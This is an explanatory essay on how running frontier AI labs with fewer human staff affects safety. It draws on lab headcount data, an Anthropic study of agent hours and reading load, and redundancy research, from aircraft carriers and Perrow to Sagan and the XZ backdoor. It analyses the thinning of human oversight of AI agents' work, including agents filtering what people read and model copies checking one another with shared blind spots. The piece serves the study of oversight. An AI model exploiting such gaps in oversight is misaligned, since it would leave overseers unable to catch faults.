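# Safety consequences of running frontier AI labs with far fewer people

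## What it means for an AI lab to have fewer people

A frontier lab is a company or project that develops the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another is xAI, which makes the Grok models and has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Until recently, people at these companies did nearly all the work of making a new model, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments and interpreting the results. They now hand a growing part of that work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An engineer might ask an agent why a training run failed, leave it to read the logs and try repairs, and come back to a proposed fix. This use of AI to develop AI is called automated AI research.

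AI labs have begun to measure this change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents' work, and how the company divides its computing power.

If agents keep improving, a lab may eventually need few human staff. This matters for safety because staff do useful things outside their job descriptions, such as spotting a fault in a colleague's system or refusing a bad order. But a smaller staff may also be safer in some ways, because anyone with access to a valuable model could steal it. Both arguments depend on what "fewer people" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

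### Three meanings of "fewer people"

The plainest is total staff, the number of people on the payroll.

A lab can also have fewer people relative to the work its AI agents produce. If its staff doubles while its agents' output grows tenfold, it has a fifth as many people per unit of output, so each piece of agent work gets a fifth of the human attention it did before.

The last count is the number of people who know of or must approve a given critical act, such as starting a large training run, changing the rules that shape a model's behaviour, or copying a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). This count depends more on rules and secrecy than on how many people the lab employs. Two people may be enough to copy the weights at a lab of 5,000, while everyone at a lab of 50 may hear of it within hours.

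These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 while its agents' work grows eighteenfold, and its managers move the approval of training runs from a committee of twelve to a group of three. Total staff has tripled, but staff per unit of agent work has fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, and the number of approvers has fallen to a quarter. Conversely, a lab could dismiss half its staff and raise the number of signatures required to copy the model weights from one to five.

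A lab can employ many people and still involve only a few of them in major decisions. In August 2026 Google moved Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chief executive of Google DeepMind, into a chairman's role and placed the lab's daily operations under an executive who reports to Google's chief executive. Rumours of a power shift had circulated for months, but Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, described the London staff as shocked by the announcement.

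### Has total staff fallen?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind it has not. All three have grown, and quickly.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, still gave roughly 4,500 in July, so either hiring had started slowly or the figure was out of date. The earlier trend is clearer for technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates from the data company Zeki that research and advanced engineering roles grew by 97% a year at OpenAI, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI's rate, technical staff would nearly quadruple in two years. Zeki uses public information to track 20,900 people in these roles at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical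 staff.

Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees in October 2026, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had tripled in size in a year, which suggests it had about 1,200 employees in the autumn of 2025.

Published headcounts for Google DeepMind differ. Woo's *Google DeepMind* gives 5,600 employees in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives 4,013 in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023. The sources may count different Google employees as DeepMind staff, but on either count the lab has more than doubled in size. Its growth is slowing. According to Zeki's figures, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in spring 2023, compared with about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026.

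xAI is the lab that has lost people. It made an early cut to its data annotators, who sort and label the examples a model learns from. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s xAI Lays Off at Least 500 Staff* reports that their main Slack channel shrank from more than 1,500 members to just over 1,000 between a Friday afternoon and that evening. By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Elon Musk's co-founders had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). After SpaceX bought the company, more than 50 of Grok's researchers and engineers left, by the count in Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. In November SpaceX dismissed about 60 more people, most of the team behind Grok's image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

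Even this case is unclear. In August SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and gained a new group of AI staff. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays an account of Musk telling them that xAI had fallen behind and that they were the way to catch up. xAI therefore does not seem to have stopped needing people. No frontier lab is yet known to have shrunk because its agents do the work.

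### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The best evidence on staff per unit of AI work comes from inside one company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) examines how agents had changed work there. It draws on employment records, logs of AI use, output figures for particular jobs, staff surveys, Slack patterns, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and conversations with 17 employees. The definitions behind the figures matter a good deal, and *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary for software developers, sets them out one by one.

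The best-known figure compares agent hours with human hours. Wilmers and colleagues added up the time that agents spent computing or using tools in interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. They included any helper agents that the first agent launched and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. For human hours, they multiplied the headcount by a 40-hour week. Agent hours overtook human hours in March 2026, and by August the ratio was 6 to 1 across the company and 19 to 1 in its research organisation. The full ratio must be higher, because the August figures leave out agents that run with no employee directing them, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, points out. But agent hours measure only activity, and in one hour an agent may do a day's worth of human work or make no progress.

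By the summer, engineers were committing code (saving finished batches of changes) at 5.1 times the rate of December 2025. To separate the effect of agents from other changes at the company, which was tripling in size, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had taken up agents with 74 who had not. They counted someone as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and allowed for fixed differences between individuals and between calendar months. Adopters went on to add much more code. But engineers chose when to adopt, which Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge as a limit, because people may have taken up agents just as they started work that needed a lot of code.

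The study also compares the quality of code that agents wrote with that of code the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. People later deleted or reverted the two at similar rates. This is some reassurance about ordinary bugs, but people remove faulty code only after noticing the fault. The test therefore misses unnoticed faults, which should become more common as people read less of the code.

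Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of new technical hires also fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In non-technical departments the share hardly moved. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said in April 2026 that they had cut hiring because of AI. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) rightly stresses that the junior figures are shares. Anthropic still hires more technical staff than it used to.

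People's daily work has shifted towards supervision. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. In a sample of 2,000 one-line session summaries sorted by an automatic classifier, the share of sessions classed as "meta-work", such as planning for other agents, reviewing them or building dashboards to watch them, rose from 10% to 22%. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a 16% rise even for technical staff who manage nobody.

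The most telling number for safety is the reading load. Wilmers and colleagues took the volume of text that a week of agent sessions produces for one person, converted it at 0.75 words per token (the unit in which models process text), and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
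|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who wanted people to read everything agents write in a week, some 6.4 million words, would need more than ten full-time readers. Presumably nobody needs to read all of it, since much of it is working notes. But someone has to decide which parts to skip, and at these volumes another agent increasingly makes that decision.

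Outside readers have criticized the study. Park notes that an AI company was studying itself and released totals and charts without the raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, observes that the study doesn't address whether keeping agents busy is good for the business. He also points to an engineer's complaint that agents raise trivial requests and real emergencies with the same urgency. Automation researchers have long held that a good team member, human or machine, needs some model of what its colleagues are doing and when to interrupt them, and Hochstein thinks these agents lack it. He also worries that if the industry stops hiring junior staff, it will eventually run out of senior staff.

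These are fair complaints, and the last is arguably the most serious for safety, because people need some way to develop the judgment that Anthropic's managers now hire for. None of them reverses the main finding. If the true ratio were 3 to 1, or 12 to 1, a company with three times the staff would still give each hour of AI work much less human attention than it did a year before.

### What staff do besides their assigned work

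Having fewer people matters even if the work gets done, because people at a lab do at least five things for safety on top of the jobs they are paid for.

1. They notice. Someone reading a colleague's code sees that a result looks wrong, though checking it was not their task. This can thin out before anybody leaves. In an earlier Anthropic study, staff reported that questions which used to go to colleagues now went first to Claude, the company's model, and one regretted that juniors came with questions less often.
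2. They understand. Between them, staff carry a picture of how the systems fit together, including the parts that nobody wrote down.
3. They refuse. An order needs someone to carry it out, and that person can say no or resign.
4. They report. An employee who sees wrongdoing can tell a manager, the board, a regulator or the press.
5. They stand between a leader and a unilateral act. This works even when nobody objects. A leader who needs twenty people's help has to explain the plan to twenty people, and has to expect that some will balk. A leader with agents may need to explain it to no one.

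Google's staff did several of these things in 2026. Their numbers helped them object publicly but did not let them block the company's decisions. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June, after months of internal advocacy that Turner says achieved nothing. In May a group of London staff began campaigning for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service. Nolan describes the union bid as an attempt to win back waning leverage.

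Having more people also creates risks. Each additional person with access could be a thief or spy, or could be bribed by someone else. And when a hundred people could report a fault, each can leave it to the others, which a single named owner can't do. Whether a lab gets safer or more dangerous as it shrinks depends on how quickly each of these effects changes with the number of people.

### The example lab

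A hypothetical lab makes such changes easier to calculate. Its technical staff falls from 1,000 to 50, but it does the same amount of research because agents take over the rest of the work. The figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts for any real company.

At 40 hours each, the original staff worked 40,000 hours a week, and the remaining 50 work 2,000. If an hour of agent work replaces an hour of human work, agents must supply the other 38,000, or 19 agent hours for every human hour. Wilmers and colleagues found the same ratio in Anthropic's research organisation in August 2026. The match is a coincidence of round numbers, and Anthropic's agents mostly add to the work of a growing staff, whereas the example lab's agents replace staff who have left. Still, human attention is already spread as thinly in Anthropic's research organisation as in the example lab, although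 no lab does that much research with so few staff.

The number of people who know about or take part in a critical act depends on how the example lab makes its cuts from 1,000 employees to 50. If one employee in ten knew of a sensitive project before the cuts and the same proportion knows now, the number falls from 100 to five. The lab can keep a rule that two people must approve any copy of the model's weights, but the second approver now comes from a pool of 49 colleagues instead of 999.

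## When spare people catch errors and when they do not

Suppose a training run at the example lab contains a fault, and looking for it is nobody's job. Each employee still has some chance of coming across it, perhaps while reading a log for another reason. Call that chance p, and assume for now that whether one person notices has no bearing on whether another does. One person misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n employees miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them notices is therefore

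1 − (1 − p)^n.

Applied to the example lab before and after its cuts, the formula gives these figures:

| Each person's chance of noticing | Chance that someone notices, 1,000 staff | Chance that someone notices, 50 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | nearly 100% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.5% |

Cutting a lab from 1,000 people to 50 hardly changes its chance of catching a fault that one person in ten would spot, but it greatly reduces the chance of catching a subtle one. When each person's chance p of noticing a fault is very small, the chance that at least one of n people notices it is close to n times p, so losing 95% of the staff lowers the chance of catching the fault by about 95%.

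The remaining 50 people might make up for this by noticing more. To keep the 63% chance in the third row, each would need a probability p of about 2%, twenty times the old figure. Some improvement is plausible, since people in a small team see more of one another's work. But each person also has far more agent output to review, which lowers p.

The formula also wrongly treats everyone as equally well placed to catch a fault. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 work close enough to see it, and each has a 5% chance of catching it. The chance that at least one of them does is 64%. If the lab keeps all 20 and dismisses the others, the chance stays at 64%. If it cuts at random, it will keep, on average, one of the 20, and the chance falls to 5%.

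### Blind spots that everyone shares

Engineers use the same arithmetic for machines. They use the term redundancy for having more people or parts than a task needs, so that one can catch or make up for another's failure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes an illustration from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each has a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a hundred. A third such circuit reduces the chance that all fail to one in a thousand.

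*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea of redundancy to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to get a reliable computer out of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and trusting the majority. Engineers soon found that redundancy also let them credit a system with far higher reliability than laboratory tests could demonstrate, by multiplying the failure rates of its separate parts. If two parts each fail once in 10,000 uses, the multiplication gives one joint failure in 100 million.

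That is correct only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that one in a hundred of each part's failures comes from something that also disables the other. The chance of losing both is then about one in a million, a hundred times higher than the result of multiplying the two probabilities. A failure in which one cause disables several supposedly independent checks at once is called a common-cause failure.

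Downer's cases show how badly experts can misjudge the chance that backups will fail together. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The engines restarted at lower altitude, and the crew landed safely. The aviation industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. An identical backup took over and shut down milliseconds later for the same reason. Copies of one AI model that check one another's work share this weakness.

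People can also fail from a common cause. Suppose that in 20% of cases the fault lies where nobody at the lab would think to look, perhaps because everyone trusts the same faulty dashboard. In the other 80%, each of the n staff notices independently with probability p, as before. The chance that someone notices becomes 0.8 × [1 − (1 − p)^n], which cannot exceed 80% however many people the lab hires. With p = 0.01, the chance is 32% for a staff of 50, 76% for 300 and 80% for 1,000. Going from 300 people to 1,000 therefore adds about four percentage points. An outsider who would spot one in ten of the faults in the shared blind spot adds two points, far more than another thousand insiders would.

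Yellman (2006) divides related failures into those that spread from one part to the next and those with a common external cause. The ash cloud was an external cause. A spreading failure destroyed a DC-10 in 1989, when its tail engine exploded and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems. Staff errors can be related in the same two ways. A respected engineer who declares a result sound can start a failure that spreads, because colleagues then stop checking it. Asking people for their opinions separately would help with that, but not with the faulty dashboard, which is an external cause. To catch that error, someone needs a different source of information.

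### Overlapping duties on an aircraft carrier

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping units can make an agency more reliable than its parts, while an agency with no duplication breaks down when any one part does. He was criticizing the common habit among managers of treating overlap as waste.

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began in 1984 to study organisations that seemed to work this way, where hazards were routine and accidents rare. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their best-known account, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), describes flight operations on United States Navy carriers.

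When an aircraft lands on a carrier, cables across the deck catch its tail hook, and four arresting-gear engines slow the cables. The crew has to set these engines for each aircraft's speed and weight. The hook can tear out if they set them for too heavy an aircraft, and the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea if they set them for one that is too light.

The crew identifies the aircraft, and four separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, so a slip by one team affects only one engine. People in the control tower and at the landing signal officer's station both repeat the settings aloud, while up to a dozen others around the ship listen in. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced sailors don't follow this chatter word by word. They know how a correct landing sounds and react almost instantly when something sounds wrong.

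They can do this because their duties overlap. Most officers and many senior enlisted sailors know several jobs besides their own, so a listener can recognise a mistake in someone else's work. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations, without asking permission, when something looks dangerous. A superior may criticise the decision afterwards, but sailors aren't punished for a mistaken halt and are often praised publicly for a correct one.

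La Porte and Paula Consolini described the same pattern more generally in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). These organisations follow rank in quiet periods. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever knows the task best, and it returns to the hierarchy when the pace slows. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe called this "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001) and listed it with four other habits, including treating small failures as warnings and refusing to settle for simple explanations.

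By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million engine settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. But the Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can say how many errors the listeners caught, or whether four listeners would have done as well as twelve. Comparisons of real staffing levels, such as those in cockpits, reactor control rooms and hospital wards, are better suited to that question.

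For a shrinking lab, the most useful part of the study may be how the Navy gets redundancy without many spare sailors. A ship has little room for them, so units work somewhat below capacity in order to be able to take on a failed unit's tasks, and people train for jobs they do not normally do. A lab of 50 could do both, but not if it chose that number because 50 fully occupied people could just about do the work. The training also takes time. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to the crew and equipment.

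They also credit the carriers' high turnover, which might seem dangerous. New officers keep questioning established procedures, and long-serving petty officers have to defend those procedures. A lab that hires fewer juniors, as Anthropic has in relative terms, gets less of this questioning.

### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a much gloomier lesson from another hazardous industry after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), and *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains it. The theory concerns systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot quickly understand, and tight coupling means that a change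 in one part rapidly changes others. In such systems, small failures combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Perrow concluded that these systems will have accidents whatever their operators do, and that extra safety devices only add more parts that can interact.

In 1966, a safety device caused an accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. The reactor's builders had covered six metal flow guides with thin zirconium liners to protect them from molten material. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* recounts that two liners came loose in the liquid sodium that cooled the reactor. The flow carried them up against the bottom of the core, where they blocked the coolant, and two fuel elements partly melted. Workers later concluded that the guides had no useful safety function and removed them.

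The carriers work despite being crowded, fast and complicated, but Dulac and colleagues do not think this refutes Perrow. In peacetime a carrier can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere, so its operations are more loosely coupled than they look. Air traffic controllers also loosen coupling by keeping aircraft far apart. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other hazardous activities. They also quote La Porte and Consolini's statement that these organisations decide with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". By Perrow's definition, a system that people understand so well is not interactively complex. *Organizing for Reliability* also points out that the original researchers studied subunits such as flight operations, which may not represent a whole ship or navy.

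The point about knowledge is probably the most important one for AI labs. A sailor can hear a wrong setting because the whole crew knows what the right one would be. With a new training method, nobody yet knows what normal results look like, so people checking for errors have less to compare the results with, and adding more people does not fix that.

But Dulac and colleagues also identify a weakness in Perrow's pessimism. He considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the links between parts or install interlocks that make a dangerous action impossible. A lab with few people could do the same, for example by running a simpler system of agents if it cannot watch a complicated one.

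### Sagan's three ways for redundancy to backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan applied these doubts to people. He was responding to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. He warned that extra protection can reduce safety, and gave three reasons.

One is common-cause failure, which Sagan calls "common-mode error". In extracts reprinted by Farnam Street, he uses the example of jet engines. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the sums easy, an aircraft with one engine would be lost 10% of the time. With two engines the figure would fall to about 8%, but with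 three it would rise to nearly 12%, and with four to 15%. Boeing made a similar calculation, with far more reliable engines, when it decided to give the 777 two engines. Among guards or lab staff, the equivalent is an extra person who turns out to be working for an enemy.

Social shirking is the tendency to take less care when others are checking as well. It affects people but not brake circuits, because people know they have backups. *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, gives Sagan's example from August 2007, when crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. Nobody double-checked the missile type, because everyone assumed someone else would. The pilots flew to a base in Louisiana believing they carried conventional weapons. The aircraft spent more than 24 hours on runways at the two bases without the usual nuclear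 guards.

Sagan's remaining worry is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risk. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber O-rings in a critical booster joint, with the second as a backup. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold might affect the seals. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. Both rings failed in the cold, so this was also a common-cause failure. Others explain the launch decision differently. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, for example, blames years of rules and habits that had made flying with known flaws seem normal. Still, one manager later said the group had relied on the second ring when considering what would happen if the engineers were right.

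These examples establish that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. That depends on numbers which Sagan had to assume. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much the assumptions matter. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried two milder versions, in which each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or by 0.95. The noticing formula turns each assumption into a figure for the whole force:

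| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points each time | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's model, adding a third guard slightly reduces security, and a force of six is useless. In the last column, each new guard helps. Bunn rightly finds it implausible that large forces would be useless, given how many sites around the world employ them, but acknowledges that nobody has published data on how security actually changes as guards are added. Larger forces might even make each guard more effective, because guards who expected to win would be more likely to stay. Some guards at nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned.

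*How a System Backfires*, by Ghaffarzadegan, simulates Sagan's three mechanisms in a guard force. Infiltration made security fall as the force grew, because hiring outran the managers' ability to supervise new guards. Neither shirking nor overcompensation reduced security on its own. With shirking, under the assumed figures, the site needs about 17 guards to do the work of ten attentive ones. Overcompensation led managers to open more risky facilities until infiltration became critical. When managers expanded supervision along with the force, most of the problem went away. The simulation gives a reason to worry more about common causes than about shirking, but it has no field data behind it, and Ghaffarzadegan built in a floor below which shirking could not push a guard's effectiveness.

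Real cases are hard to sort between the two. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed that year, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, and Norman suspects that they missed the error partly because there were so many of them. He may be right, but even diligent reviewers would have missed it if they had all relied on the same wrong drawing.

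### The volunteer's dilemma

Someone who notices a problem also has to report it. Reporting a suspicious result takes time, may annoy a colleague, and is embarrassing if the result turns out to be fine. Everyone who has noticed the problem would like it fixed but would prefer that someone else report it.

Diekmann (1985) modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n people decides whether to act without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person acts, everyone gains a benefit b, and each person who acts loses a smaller amount, c. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything.

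A person on their own will always act, since b − c is better than nothing. With two or more people, suppose that each acts with the same probability q. For anyone to be willing to leave it to chance, acting and waiting must pay equally well. Acting pays b − c for certain. Waiting pays b unless all of the other n − 1 people also wait, so it is worth b × [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)] on average. Setting the two equal gives

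(1 − q)^(n−1) = c/b, and so 1 − q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody acts when all n people wait. The chance of that is (1 − q)^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

The exponent is 2 for two people and falls towards 1 as the group grows. Because c/b is a fraction, a smaller exponent means a larger result, so the chance that nobody acts rises with the size of the group. If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the numbers are these:

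| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 50 | 3% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 20% |

This is the best mathematical argument for small teams, but it holds only for very small ones. Going from five people to one removes a 13% chance that nobody speaks up, while going from 1,000 to 50 reduces that chance by less than one percentage point. A lab can get this benefit without shrinking by making one named person responsible for each kind of problem.

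The argument also assumes that everyone has already noticed the fault. In the earlier example, each employee has a 1% chance of spotting it. At the example lab's original size, about ten people notice it, and if they all know about one another, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of them reports it. With 50 people, that chance cannot exceed 39%, even if everyone who notices speaks up at once, because 61% of the time nobody notices.

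### Do larger groups really stand by?

Psychologists call the reluctance to act when others are present the bystander effect. John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. During the conversation, another participant, who was actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

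That supports Diekmann's result less than it seems to, because the victim's chance of getting help hardly changed even though each person became much less likely to act. If two listeners each act independently with a probability of 62%, at least one of them acts 86% of the time. With five listeners at 31% each, the figure is 84%. In laboratory versions of the volunteer's dilemma, people also volunteer more often than the equilibrium implies, and large groups do not reliably do worse than small ones.

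*The Bystander-Effect* (2011), by Peter Fischer, Joachim Krueger and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 105 effects from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, which are easier to recognise, and smaller when the bystanders knew one another.

In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot, Lasse Suonperä Liebst and colleagues studied CCTV recordings of 219 public arguments and assaults in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 91% of them at least one bystander stepped in, for instance by calming or holding back an aggressor, and usually several did. Contrary to the equilibrium, the more bystanders there were, the more likely someone was to help.

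It is debatable how far this applies to an AI lab. An odd curve in a training log is more ambiguous than a fist fight. When a situation is ambiguous, people check whether others seem worried, and if everyone does this, they all conclude that nothing is wrong. AI lab staff may therefore behave more like the subjects in the experiments than like the people on the recordings. But staff know one another, many have relevant expertise, and they can discuss what they see, unlike the students in separate rooms. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that a large lab would stay silent more often than a small one.

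### The XZ backdoor

On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, told a public security mailing list that someone had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. The backdoor would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ and winning the trust of its lone, overstretched maintainer, eventually gaining the right to publish new versions.

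Freund found the backdoor by accident. While preparing a test machine for database measurements, Freund noticed that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time and that logins took about half a second longer than they should have. Freund also remembered strange error messages from automated database tests a few weeks earlier, and the two clues led to XZ. By then the backdoor had reached several test versions of Linux, but not most of the stable releases that companies run on their servers.

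The case fits the noticing formula well. A vast number of people used or could inspect the software, and for almost all of them p was practically zero. People who read the public source code also shared a blind spot. They could not have found the whole attack, because Jia Tan had put a crucial piece of it only in the packaged releases. Freund found the attack by measuring how long a login took.

The discovery of the XZ backdoor is often described as luck, and that kind of luck depends on how many curious people are doing unrelated work. A lab that hands its performance tests to agents would lose some of these chances, unless the agents investigate unexplained half-second delays as Freund did. We also can't infer much from one discovery about how often backdoors are caught, since nobody can count the ones that remain undiscovered. The attack got as far as it did because the project effectively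 had one maintainer.

### When an extra person adds safety

If nothing else changes, adding one person to a staff of n raises the chance that someone notices the fault by p(1 − p)^n. For the fault with p = 0.01, the 51st employee adds about 0.6 percentage points and the 1,001st adds almost nothing. Extra people therefore help most at a lab that has few. Doubling the small example lab from 50 people to 100 would raise its chance of noticing this fault from 39% to 63%.

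Adding a person usually changes how the others behave too, because they may relax. If p is small and everyone becomes equally less attentive, adding one person to a group of n helps only if attentiveness falls by less than about 1/(n + 1). A second checker is therefore worth having unless both end up less than half as careful as the first was alone, but in a group of 50 the margin is only 2%. This is a good reason not to add a fifty-first signature to an approval form, but a much weaker reason not to add a fifty-first colleague who comes across faults in the course of other work, since hardly anyone relies on such a person to catch them.

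The newcomer also needs to be able to see something the others cannot, for example because they collect separate measurements or come from a different field. Another engineer with the same training who reads the same dashboard mostly covers what the lab already covers. The newcomer needs spare time as well, because an employee who spends the whole week clearing requests from agents will not investigate a half-second delay.

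An extra person could also do harm. In Sagan's example, a third engine made the aircraft less safe because any engine could destroy it. A lab can often separate the benefit of extra people from this risk by letting many people read logs and results but very few change a model or copy its weights. Anyone who sees a problem should be able to stop a run, as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing, because a mistaken halt wastes only a few hours of computing. Restarting the run can require a second person.

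## What happened when other hazardous work was done by smaller crews

Airlines, power companies, hospitals and a space agency have run dangerous work with fewer people than before, and several of these cases have data on what followed. The evidence is uneven because managers seldom cut a crew without changing other things too. Accidents may fall because the machines got better, or a disaster may come from an old fault that a bigger crew would also have missed.

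### Airliners: from three in the cockpit to two

According to *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*, two pilots, relying heavily on the aircraft's systems, now do the work that took five people in the jet airliners of the 1950s. The last position eliminated was the flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and electrical systems. In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the new DC-9-80 airliner for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association objected, and President Reagan appointed a three-member task force to settle the dispute.

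The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) analysed 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It classed 74 of them as "crew-related" because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Measure | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
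| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large gap in the first row comes mainly from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s, which had three-person crews. The differences in the other two rows go in opposite directions because the three-person aircraft flew longer trips, and neither is statistically significant. McLucas and colleagues also reviewed the original accident files, but the investigators had never considered whether crew size mattered.

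They concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews, which is slightly stronger than the data support. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents for two-person crews and 51 for three-person crews. With numbers this small, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could be anywhere from about half the three-person rate to about 40% above it.

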